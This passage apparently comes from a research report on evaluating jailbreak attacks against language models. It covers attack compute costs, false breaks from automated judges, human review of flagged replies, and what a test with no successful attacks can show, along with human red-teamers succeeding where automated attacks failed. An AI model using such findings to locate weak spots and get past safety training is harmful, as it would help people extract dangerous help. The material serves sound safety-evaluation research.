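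The computation required also varied between kinds of harm. An attacker using templates on Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a model with additional safety training, needed about five times as much computation to reach the halfway point for harassment as for cybercrime. The extra training had raised the overall requirement from 21 to 25 trillion operations per behaviour, but for cybercrime and other illegal activities, an attacker gained more successes per unit of computation than before. An attacker who would accept help with any crime might therefore have found the model easier to exploit after the training.

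The halfway point doesn't match any of the three attackers' goals. A multi-target attacker stops at the first success, which may come much earlier, while a universal attacker has to continue until even the hardest behaviours succeed. Researchers could use the same experimental records to measure how much computation an attacker spends before the first success.

### False breaks

Judges' mistakes matter more as the list of behaviours gets longer. The judge in the earlier example, which wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, has a 64% chance of producing at least one false break across 50 behaviours and an 87% chance across 100. The table gives the figures for the four set sizes in the proposed experiment. Its last column gives the highest error rate that keeps the chance of a false break to 5%.

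| Behaviours | Chance of a false break with a 2% error rate | Error rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 87% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.005% |

In an experiment that used such a judge, multi-target attacks would therefore appear to succeed more often on longer lists, even if every model refused everything.

Automated judges often wrongly flag more than 2% of harmless replies. Song and colleagues compared two judges with human labels on replies from five models. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless replies from one model and none from another. The other judge, a GPT model, wrongly flagged between 0% and 18%. A judge can also be unreliable despite a low false-alarm rate. On one model's replies, the GPT judge raised no false alarms but agreed with the human labels only 13% of the time, so it must have missed most of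 the harmful replies.

Some judging mistakes happen because the attack changes the request. In an example from Ehghaghi and colleagues, the attacking model was supposed to get advice on downloading pirated files without being caught. It kept softening the request until it was asking how to share open-source software, and the judge counted the harmless answer as a success. In other cases, the model tries to help with a harmful request but gives a useless answer. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) tested 37 jailbreak methods on 313 forbidden requests and found that methods that made models more willing to answer also tended to make their answers less competent. It argues that most earlier judges gave too much weight to willingness.

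Human review helps, but the published figures need to reflect it. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to flag harmful replies to the automated attacks, and people then checked every flagged reply. They found that GPT-4o often flagged partial answers and harmful text unrelated to the request. They say they counted a success only when GPT-4o and the human reviewer agreed.

However, the successes in their results table add up to 464, the number of replies they say GPT-4o flagged. The table may therefore include replies that the reviewers rejected. If the reviewers rejected AutoDAN's only success against RR, its average would fall by just 0.4 percentage points, but its any-one score would change from success to failure.

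Using several judges also reduces false breaks. The study of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges called the reply harmful. If each judge made independent mistakes on 2% of harmless replies, four or more would be wrong together less than once in a million replies. Judges often share weaknesses, such as being misled by a confident tone, so the true rate would be higher. People can usually read every reply that a judge flags, since 1,000 harmless replies and a 2% error rate would produce only about 20 false alarms.

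### What a clean result can show

A test with no successful attacks also has limited meaning. Suppose an attack would succeed on a share p of all the behaviours a model should refuse, and testers try it on n of them, chosen independently at random. The chance that they see no success is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

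If an attack fails on all 100 behaviours in a test, it could still work on up to about 3% of the full list, at 95% confidence. For a list of 10,000 behaviours, that would be 300. If the attack fails on all 1,000 behaviours in a larger test, the upper limit falls to 0.3%. To have a 95% chance of finding a weakness that affects one behaviour in 1,000, testers would need to try about 3,000 behaviours.

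The limit is higher if behaviours are similar. In the earlier example of 100 behaviours in ten identical groups, testers would have only ten independent results, so a clean test would be consistent with an attack that works on about 26% of groups.

Researchers choose the behaviours in test sets such as HarmBench rather than sampling them at random, and developers can train against the public ones. The 3/n rule therefore gives the most that a clean result can establish.

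More importantly, the rule applies only to the attack that the testers used. Three of the six automated attacks never succeeded against the model protected by LAT. For each of these, the rule gives an upper limit of about 1.25% on the success rate, but people succeeded on 75.4% of the same behaviours. Cygnet's developers had reported that no automated text attack succeeded, but people then succeeded on 70.4% of behaviours. Conditions may have differed between the two Cygnet tests, but probably not by enough to explain that gap.

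Estimates of how hard the behaviours are also depend on how researchers treat failures. In Biroli's tests with 400 requests, a few never produced a harmful answer, so their success rates were too low to measure. Leaving them out made the models look weaker than they were. For one Llama model, it reduced the estimated average difficulty from 2.75 to 2.05 on Biroli's logarithmic scale. This matters most for named-target and universal attackers, who may need a harmful answer to one of those requests. It doesn't change how many queries a multi-target attacker needs to get a harmful answer to the easiest request.
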